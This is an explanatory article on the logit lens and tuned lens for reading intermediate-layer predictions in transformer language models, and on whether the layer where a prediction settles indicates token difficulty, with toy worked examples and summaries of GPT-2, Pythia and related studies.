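# The logit lens and settling depth: whether the layer at which a language model's prediction stabilises shows how easy the prediction is

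## How a transformer builds its next-token prediction

The logit lens is a technique for studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction by passing vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the intermediate layers to get a provisional prediction from each. For many tokens, the provisional predictions stop changing before the last layer. The layer at which they stop is called the settling depth, and researchers have taken it as a sign of how easy a token is to predict, how confident the model is, or how hard it is reasoning. Judging these interpretations requires knowing what the layers do to a vector and what "easy" could mean.

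### One position, from embedding to probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The vector for the final "the" then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, which have the same structure but different weights. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the word after "the".

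Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mixture of what they contain. It is the only place where information moves between positions. The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two updates as

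$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. The attention step also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which this shorthand omits. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before each sublayer. Older models also subtract the mean, while many newer ones only divide by the root mean square.

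Each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream is the only channel through which the components pass information across layers and positions. Any partial prediction that later layers can use must therefore be in the stream.

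After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary and a two-dimensional residual stream, and its normalised final vector is (2, 1). Each word's logit is the dot product of that vector with the word's column of the unembedding matrix. The column for "mat" is (1.5, 1), so its logit is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4.

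| Word | Unembedding column | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 0.844 |
| sofa | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.114 |
| moon | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.042 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a word whose logit is two higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely, whatever the logits of the remaining words.

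The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split the final logits into separate contributions from the embedding, every attention head (attention sublayers consist of several heads working in parallel) and every MLP. The split is exact only if one treats the scale of the final normalisation as fixed.

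A transformer with no layers would multiply the embedding directly by the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it could do is approximate how often one token follows another, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack". A full model keeps this direct path and adds the layers' outputs to it. A little of the prediction may therefore be present before the first layer runs, although the residual stream mainly represents the current token at that point. Jurafsky and Martin write that by the final layer it usually represents the next token.

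### Describing one distribution and comparing two

The model's output is a whole distribution, and confidence is a matter of how concentrated that distribution is. There are several ways to put a number on it. The top probability is the largest entry, 0.844 in the toy case. The margin is the top probability minus the runner-up's, here 0.73. Entropy takes in every entry:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

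Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.76 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits for three words.

Top probability, entropy and margin usually agree on which of two predictions is more confident. But the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, and the other two measures rank them differently. The first is more confident by entropy (1 bit against 1.5) because it gives the third word zero probability, but less confident by margin (0 against 0.25) because its top two words are tied. None of the three measures takes the right answer into account, so a model can score as confident and still be wrong.

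Saying that a prediction has stopped changing requires a distance between two distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise from expecting $Q$ when the words come from $P$. Suppose the final distribution over mat, sofa and moon is $P$ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), in rounder numbers than before, and an intermediate layer gives $Q$ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), with "sofa" still ahead. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.57 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.76 bits, so the order matters. The divergence also has no upper limit. If $Q$ gave "mat" a probability of zero, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite.

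The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example, $M$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the two terms are 0.174 and 0.134 bits before halving, and the JSD is 0.154 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the JSD, which never exceeds one bit. To compare intermediate predictions, Csordás and colleagues use KL, whereas Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, chose JSD because it is symmetric and bounded. There is no fixed conversion between a KL threshold for "close enough" and a JSD threshold.

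### Difficulty of a token, an example and a task

People who write about settling depth apply the word "difficulty" to tokens, examples and tasks. A difficult token is a single next-token prediction that is hard to make. An example is a whole input, such as a sentence to classify or a question with one right answer. A task is a kind of problem, as when four-step questions count as harder than two-step ones. In every case, difficulty has to be measured independently of the logit lens, because otherwise the claim that difficult tokens settle late is true by definition and untestable.

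*What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) measures a token's difficulty by the smallest model in a family that reproduces it in a reference text. On school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming problems, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens in the Qwen references. The tenth of tokens that required the most compute accounted for 64 to 80% of the estimated total. Positions that needed a larger model in one family tended to need one in other families too, so this kind of difficulty is at least partly a property of the text.

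The simplest way to define a difficult example is as one the model gets wrong. *A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation* (2022), which studies stopping the computation early to save time, applies this definition to a well-trained model and warns that what is difficult for a model can differ from what is difficult for a human. Neural networks trained to predict these difficulty labels did scarcely better than always guessing the most common label. If difficulty for a model is that hard to predict from the text, it makes sense to look for a signal inside the model.

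To judge how hard a task is, researchers mostly rely on labels assigned by people. Csordás and colleagues use the difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They also use the number of hops in a question, where each hop is a fact the model must find before it can look for the next.

Even when a problem is hard, its written solution consists largely of words like "so" and "the" and numbers copied from the line above, and a very small model can predict most of them. Averaging settling depth over the whole solution therefore gives little information about the few difficult tokens. Findings about image classification, where each input gets one answer, also don't automatically apply to the tokens of a running text.

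### Uncertainty is not computational difficulty

"My sister's name is" has no predictable continuation. The best a model can do is detect that a name comes next, probably a woman's, and spread its probability over names in proportion to how common they are. This takes little computation, and more would not narrow the answer down. By contrast, "48 × 76 =" has a certain continuation, 3648, that takes several steps to compute.

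The theory of information and computation has long distinguished randomness from computational difficulty. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* lists reasons why a process can look unpredictable, and treats mechanisms that amplify uncontrolled fluctuations separately from calculations that are too hard to carry out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) bases a formal measure on a related distinction, between random content and the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Randomly generated API keys (passwords for software services) and pictures with shuffled pixels have high entropy but almost no such structure. The paper is about what a model can learn from a dataset, but the distinction is just as useful for a single prediction.

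What counts as random depends on the observer. A good pseudorandom number generator follows fixed rules, but nobody with realistic computing power can tell its output from noise without the secret seed. Similarly, the digits of a long multiplication are fully determined, but to a weak model they may as well be random. A flat output distribution can therefore mean either that there was no pattern to find or that the model failed to find it, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

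Measurements on a real model also show that unpredictability differs from difficulty. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) compared the difficulty of MATH problems with the next-token loss of the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo-7B, which is the negative log probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came. Loss fell slightly as difficulty rose (r = −0.249), whereas it should have risen if unpredictable meant hard. With loss held constant, the paper's own measure of computational effort rose with difficulty (r = 0.199). Both correlations are weak, and loss explains only about 6% of the variation in difficulty, but the negative sign is enough to rule out loss as a proxy for the work a problem requires.

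### Why early settling might mean easy

An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, even when the next word is obvious, so it does about as much arithmetic to predict "the" as to predict the last digit of a product. If some tokens still need less computation than others, the difference may lie in how many layers change the prediction. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that predictions for simple tokens stabilise early, while those for difficult tokens keep changing in the deeper layers. They illustrate this with a single answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 36 layers, chosen as a motivating example. Predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often came close to their final distribution at shallow layers. Predictions for what followed "+" or "=" and for the answer "13" settled much deeper, although "13" began to surface at earlier layers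 after its first appearance.

The transformer's architecture gives some support to the idea that easier predictions settle in earlier layers. Within one pass a transformer cannot loop back, so a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. To finish "(3 + 4) × 5 =" by calculation, the model needs the 7 in the residual stream before a later layer can multiply it by 5 to get 35. Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" doesn't require such a sequence of steps. Csordás and colleagues reason that if models solve problems by composing partial results, problems with more dependent steps should use more layers.

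However, the layer at which a prediction settles may not show how easy it was. An answer that needs many sequential steps has to come late, but one that needs few steps can come late too. Standard training scores only the prediction at the final layer, so working out "Obama" in layer 3 rather than layer 30 doesn't improve a model's score. A single layer can also do a lot of computation in parallel, so an answer that requires a wide search through stored facts might still take few steps.

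Even if easy tokens settle early, a token that settles early may not be easy, because hard tokens might settle early too, for instance on a wrong answer. Easy tokens are also so common that they make up most of almost any group. By the small-model standard above, more than nine in ten early-settling tokens would be easy even if settling depth had no connection with difficulty. Settling depth is evidence of difficulty only if hard tokens make up a clearly larger share of the tokens that settle late than of those that settle early.

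## The logit lens: reading a prediction at an intermediate layer

A transformer normally predicts the next token by applying a final normalisation and the unembedding to the vector that leaves the last layer. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so these two steps can also take a vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 5 of 48. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and called the technique the logit lens. Researchers still cite the post, *interpreting GPT*, as its origin.

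### The procedure

A reading for one position and one layer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the text as usual and save $h_l$, the residual vector after the first $l$ layers.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to $h_l$, the one that normally follows the last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one logit per token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.

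$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Applying the formula at every layer gives the prediction trajectory. This requires no training, and a single pass through the model supplies the vectors for all layers and positions. At the last layer, the formula is the model's own output step, so the trajectory always ends at the model's actual prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reach the same formula from the other end. The final vector is $h_l$ plus whatever the later layers add, so the model's output is

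$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)W_U\Big)$$

where $F_k(h_k)$ is the combined output of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer $k$. Setting the sum to zero leaves the logit lens. A reading after layer 20 is therefore the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. That quantity is well defined but artificial, because training never puts the model in such a situation.

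The derivation assumes that the model, like most leading models, normalises the input to each sublayer but not the stream itself. Some transformers instead normalise the stream after every addition, so the formula must be changed for them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network of this kind, sets the outputs of the later sublayers to zero but keeps their normalisations.

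### Three layers by hand

This example again uses the text "The cat sat on the", with a vocabulary of three words and a two-dimensional residual stream. The unembedding columns are now (3, 0) for "mat", (1, 1) for "sofa" and (0, 2) for "moon". The normalisation only divides a vector by its root mean square.

After layer 1 the residual vector is (−0.1, 0.7). Its root mean square is √((0.01 + 0.49)/2) = 0.5, so the normalised vector is (−0.2, 1.4). The logits are −0.6 for "mat", 1.2 for "sofa" and 2.8 for "moon", and the softmax gives "moon" a probability of 0.81. Layer 2 then adds (1.1, 0.3) to the residual vector, and layer 3 adds (6, 0).

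| After layer | Residual vector | Normalised | mat | sofa | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.1, 0.7) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

"Mat" is the top word from layer 2 onwards, but the distribution keeps changing. The KL divergence of a layer's distribution from the final one is 4.4 bits at layer 1 and 0.42 bits at layer 2. The prediction settles at layer 2 if only the top word has to match the final one, and at layer 3 if the whole distribution has to match.

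### Leaving out the final normalisation

Some descriptions of the lens omit the normalisation. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as the unembedding times the residual vector. In the toy model, dropping the normalisation multiplies all the logits at a layer by the same positive number, so the order of the words stays the same and only the confidence changes. At layer 1, the probability of "moon" falls from 0.81 to 0.61. At layer 3, the probability of "mat" rises from 0.91 to more than 0.99999, which no longer matches the model's own prediction.

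In real models, the residual vector tends to get longer with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found that it grew 1.74-fold over the last few layers of 12-layer models similar to the smallest GPT-2. Without the normalisation, predictions would seem to become more confident with depth partly because the vectors had grown. This would distort any measure of settling depth that compares whole distributions, but not one that tracks only the top word.

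That last point holds only for a normalisation as bare as the toy's. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write out the full operation that GPT-2 uses:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. Rescaling by $\gamma$ stretches some coordinates more than others, so skipping it can change which word ranks first. *VISIT* (2023) compared lens readings before and after the first normalisation inside GPT-2's layers. Function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. This normalisation clearly affected the ranking, and the final one, though separate, is the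 same kind of operation. Two studies that treat the normalisation differently may therefore get different settling depths from the same model. Even nostalgebraist's original plots use vectors that have been divided by $\sigma$ but not yet rescaled by $\gamma$.

### The first readings, from GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, residual vectors with 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors into logits. Nostalgebraist thought of this matrix as a dictionary. It translates the first vectors into the input tokens and the last ones into the output, so it was natural to ask whether it also translates the vectors in between into anything sensible.

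The main test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. One set of plots shows the top guess at every position and every second layer. After "GPT-3, an", some intermediate layers give "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", intermediate layers give "oreceptor" before later ones give the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess is "million", and later layers give a comma, although the actual text continues with "billion". The guesses converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not it is right.

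Predictions usually start as nonsense in the earliest layers, such as "Garland", then become shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Some tokens skip one or more of these phases.

A layer's top guess doesn't show where the other words rank, so Nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gives to the model's final top guess. (In the toy model, "mat" ranks third, then first, then first.) By the middle layers, the final guess was usually close to the top, even where the leading candidates were still in the wrong order. KL divergence, which compares each layer's distribution over the whole vocabulary with the final one, also fell smoothly after the first layer.

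These observations come from a few passages run through one model. The post reports no averages over a large body of text, so it shows that predictions often form gradually but doesn't measure how often this happens or for which tokens.

### Where the input goes

Nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's intermediate layers almost never resembled the input token, even though the residual stream starts as that token and ends as a prediction of the next one. By KL divergence, the reading after just one layer was already closer to the final output than to the input, and later readings approached the final distribution smoothly. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output across the layers, and tentatively concluded from these results that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space".

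The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out a flaw in this picture. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and it does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. A series of KL values therefore can't be read as steps along a path. The jump was also large partly because it was measured with KL divergence. The embedding decodes to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token and almost none on the words that the final layer favours, and KL divergence becomes very large in that case. Some of the values exceeded 30, the top of the colour scale.

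Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested measuring from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added those plots to the post. They still showed a sudden jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. Its rank depended on context, since three commas in the same passage had very different trajectories. The corrected finding is that the input is rarely the top guess after the first layer, though a trace of it often remains.

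### The "plasma" example

Nostalgebraist also tested a simple case of repetition. The first sentence of the prompt contains "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter". The second begins "Other times, when people say", so the next word should obviously be "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it became the top guess.

This prediction is about as easy as they get for a human reader, because the answer and the three words before it appear earlier in the text. If settling depth tracked this kind of ease, the prediction would have settled at an early layer. The number of steps doesn't explain the delay either. To copy the word, the model has to find the earlier "when people say" and retrieve what followed it. In principle, that takes two attention layers, and GPT-2 had 48.

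The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma", or it could not have copied it. The plots measured from the input show that the first occurrence survived strikingly well through the layers at its own position. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens because later ones may need to copy them, but noted as a counterexample that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in the GPT-3 passage, even at their first appearance. It also remains open whether the copying happened late or happened earlier in a form that the unembedding could not translate, because a lens reading looks the same in both cases.

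In a similar example, a text repeated itself, and even after several repetitions the pattern appeared only in readings from the upper half of the network. These examples show that a token can look trivial to a reader and still take nearly the full depth of the model to settle. Each is a single prompt, however, so they can't show that easy tokens generally settle late.

### Why the lens works, and why it need not

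The training objective doesn't require the intermediate layers to be readable, but nostalgebraist offered two reasons why they are. The first is the residual connection. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a direction that represents "mat" at the output will tend to mean something similar a few layers earlier, unless there is a reason for some layer to change it.

The second reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. If a computation needs a total weight of 4, doing it all in one layer would incur a penalty of 4² = 16, while spreading it evenly over four layers would incur only 4 × 1² = 4. Training should therefore favour many small changes in the same direction over one large one. Together, the two reasons would explain a smooth approach to the output. The post did not test them, and nostalgebraist conceded that they don't explain why the input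 fades so abruptly.

Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. Nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vectors arbitrarily at each layer. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it loses no information, but the unembedding would no longer fit the intermediate vectors and the lens would return gibberish.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove a version of this as part of a method for shrinking models. Let $Q_l$ be a rotation matrix for layer $l$, and let $k_l = h_l Q_l$ be the rotated residual vector. Multiplying by the transpose $Q_l^\top$ undoes the rotation. If the layers of the new model compute

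$$k_{l+1} = k_l\,Q_l^\top Q_{l+1} + F_l(k_l Q_l^\top)\,Q_{l+1}$$

then $k_{l+1}$ equals $h_{l+1} Q_{l+1}$ at every step. With no rotation at the last layer, the output is exactly that of the original model. The lens at layer $l$, however, now computes $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,Q_l W_U$ instead of $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$. In the toy model, a quarter turn after layer 2 changes (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The lens would then give "moon" a probability of 0.88, where it gave "mat" 0.58 before, and the final prediction would still be "mat" at 0.91.

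The rotation has to differ between layers to have this effect, because a rotation shared by every layer and the unembedding cancels out and leaves the lens readings unchanged. An ordinary residual connection copies the vector unchanged, but when the rotation differs between layers, the connection has to multiply the vector by an extra matrix, $Q_l^\top Q_{l+1}$, which appears in the first term of the equation. Ashkboos and colleagues had to add such matrices to the models they compressed, and so did Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *La RoSA*, who rotated Llama models layer by layer. A standard transformer has no such matrix. It could still imitate the rotation, but only by using part of each layer's output to erase old coordinates and write new ones.

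Measurements suggest that real models are somewhere in between. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models, five of which were usable, and examined the directions in which their sublayers write. Through most of the network, these directions were nearly perpendicular to the final prediction, so the unembedding would pick up little of what the layers added. Within that nearly perpendicular part of the space, the directions that carry concepts turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. The model's final prediction became and stayed the top-ranked word at layer 9.2 on average, and only in the last layer for 39% of positions. Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network before training and added a loss term to steer the geometry. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality.

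This is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's description of GPT-2 as being "in output space the whole way". The two sets of observations conflict less than they seem to, because a sensible guess in the middle layers is a looser standard than the final top word, and the models differ greatly in size. But if the middle layers work largely in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output, a late settling layer may only mean that the model converts its answer into output space late. For some model families, the plain lens produces almost nothing readable until near the final layer, which led Belrose and colleagues to develop the tuned lens, a version with a trained correction for each layer.

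### A partial view, and its current uses

Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caveat, because the method is one way of extracting information from the vectors, which probably also hold information that no ranking of tokens can express. For example, GPT-2 carried the word "plasma" through dozens of layers with little sign of it at the position where it was needed. Later layers may also overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, adds that a high probability for an intermediate result does not establish that the model later uses it.

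Researchers still commonly use the lens, with these caveats. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used it to rank the answer letters of multiple-choice questions at each layer of four models. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on commonsense questions, accuracy jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes two readings per layer to find where a model that miscounts letters suppresses the correct count. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated.

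*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies the logit lens beyond written text, to models that listen and speak at the same time. In one example, intermediate layers already decoded to "con" and "cons" when a user asking about pros and cons had just said "and".

Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets people without programming skills take such readings. Before designing it, they gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a logit-lens tutorial using a Llama model. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model's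 general behaviour from this result.

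## Where the logit lens misreads, and the lenses that correct it

The logit lens gives sensible readings on GPT-2. When nostalgebraist tried it in 2021 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design, it extracted almost nothing useful. The workaround was to run the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before decoding it:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l))\,W_U\big)$$

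This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues took readings of this kind from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on a passage from the paper that introduced the transformer. Nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. Their own method, the tuned lens, decoded plausible predictions from earlier layers with the same model and passage. By the logit lens, even the easiest word in the passage would have settled about two-thirds of the way through the network or later, and the lens itself would have caused the delay.

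The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top guess is often the input token itself, with very high probability in BLOOM. Unless the final prediction is also that token, these readings can't match it, so the prediction again appears to settle late.

### Drift between layers

The logit lens works only if a direction in the residual stream means roughly the same thing at an earlier layer as at the output. Belrose and colleagues checked this with covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates of the residual vector vary together across a large sample of text. In Pythia 12B, an open language model, the further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. The final layer's matrix often differs sharply even from those just before it. Belrose and colleagues call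 this representational drift.

A few coordinates have enormous variance. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two of them, and the smooth drift is visible only when those two are removed. They can also distort a reading directly, because the final normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, so two huge coordinates shrink all the others.

Drift can delay settling without changing what the model computes. In the earlier toy model, the quarter turn after layer 2 makes the top word settle at layer 3 instead of layer 2, although the output stays the same.

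### Bias towards particular tokens

Even where its readings make sense, the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over all positions in a large sample of text and compared it with the same average for the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the final layer predicts, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times as large, differed by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent in probability.

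Systematic bias in the logit lens undermines the idea that a prediction trajectory shows the model revising its beliefs as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster's estimates don't move in a predictable direction, because the forecaster could have made any predictable revision straight away. If the lens underrates commas at layer 10 in every text, part of any comma's later rise in probability comes from the lens's error shrinking.

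Such a bias is worse for settling depth than a uniform delay. If every token settled ten layers late, the order in which they settle would not change. But a lens that underrates commas and not nouns delays only the commas, which could then look harder to predict than the nouns even if they are no harder.

### The tuned lens

If the later layers add something far from zero on average, whatever the text, leaving out their contribution gives the unembedding a kind of vector that the model never produces at its output. The tuned lens therefore adds a constant vector $b_l$ at each layer. It also multiplies the residual vector by a square matrix $A_l$, which can undo rotations and stretching:

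$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l A_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues call each layer's affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) a translator. In the rotated toy model, the correct $A_2$ is a quarter turn in the opposite direction, which restores "mat" as the top word at layer 2.

Each translator learns to minimise the KL divergence of its reading from the model's final distribution, averaged over many positions, while the model stays frozen. The target is the model's output rather than the actual next word, so learning facts about language that the model lacks would not lower a translator's loss. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ as zero, which makes each translator equivalent to the logit lens. It runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million in total, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight data-centre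 GPUs.

The standard score for such predictions is perplexity, two to the power of the average surprise in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had uniformly lower perplexity than the logit lens on Pythia models of every size and on GPT-NeoX-20B, a related 20-billion-parameter model. Its scores also varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it had much less bias. On BLOOM, it had substantially lower perplexity whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer, so nostalgebraist's workaround of keeping that layer is not a substitute for the tuned lens.

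A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), as one would expect if translators mainly correct drift. Translators also work on fine-tuned models. Those trained for LLaMA 13B, when applied to the chat model Vicuna 13B, did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than those trained for Vicuna.

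*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) independently proposed a similar correction, a linear map that takes a vector from one layer to a later one. It predicted the next token more accurately than the plain lens across several model sizes and architectures. By its readings, GPT-2 and BERT (an older model that fills in missing words) often have the final output in early layers. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses narrow maps, which compress a 1,600-dimensional vector to 16 numbers along the way, and fits them by minimising the squared distance between the mapped vector and the real later one. Squared distance counts errors in every coordinate, including those with little effect on the prediction, whereas the tuned lens's KL training counts only errors that change the predicted distribution.

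### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A trained probe can achieve low perplexity by picking up features that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the tuned lens's output. They erased a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value, and measured how much the lens's output changed. They found the most influential direction first, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

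At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model (rank correlation 0.89). No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

Another test, on Pythia 160M, checked whether changing a vector shifts the lens's reading and the model's final output in the same way. The researchers replaced the part of the vector that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a different text. The two shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

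### Whether a trained lens does some of the later layers' work

One objection to any trained lens is that it may compute something the model has not yet computed at that layer. The usual reply is that an affine map can do very little, since it can't multiply two numbers stored in the vector or fetch a word from another position. For the largest GPT-2, each translator would have about 2.6 million trained values, compared with about 31 million in one of the model's own layers.

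But 2.6 million values can store many associations. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the country where the Sphinx stands is", and the vector at layer 20 represents Egypt but not yet Cairo, which later layers look up. If the model often outputs "Cairo" in the translator's training text when the layer-20 vector represents Egypt, the translator can learn to turn some of the Egypt direction into the Cairo direction. The tuned lens then gives "Cairo" at layer 20, before the model has looked it up.

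The causal tests can't rule this out. Erasing Egypt would change both the lens's reading and the model's output, because the later layers use Egypt to compute Cairo. Swapping Egypt for Japan would move both towards Tokyo. The lens would do well on both tests while showing a prediction that the model had not yet made.

Something like this happens in a large model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model reached by way of "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" before layer 58, then "Mars", then "red". The prediction therefore settles at least 20 percentage points of depth earlier under the tuned lens than under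 the logit lens.

They also found that, in roughly the first third of the model, removing the constant $b_l$ made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's, so its advantage at those layers came almost entirely from a correction that is the same for every text. The best constant guess under KL training is the model's average output, in which common tokens such as "the" and the comma rank highest. A position where the model ends up predicting "the" may therefore look settled almost from the start because "the" is common.

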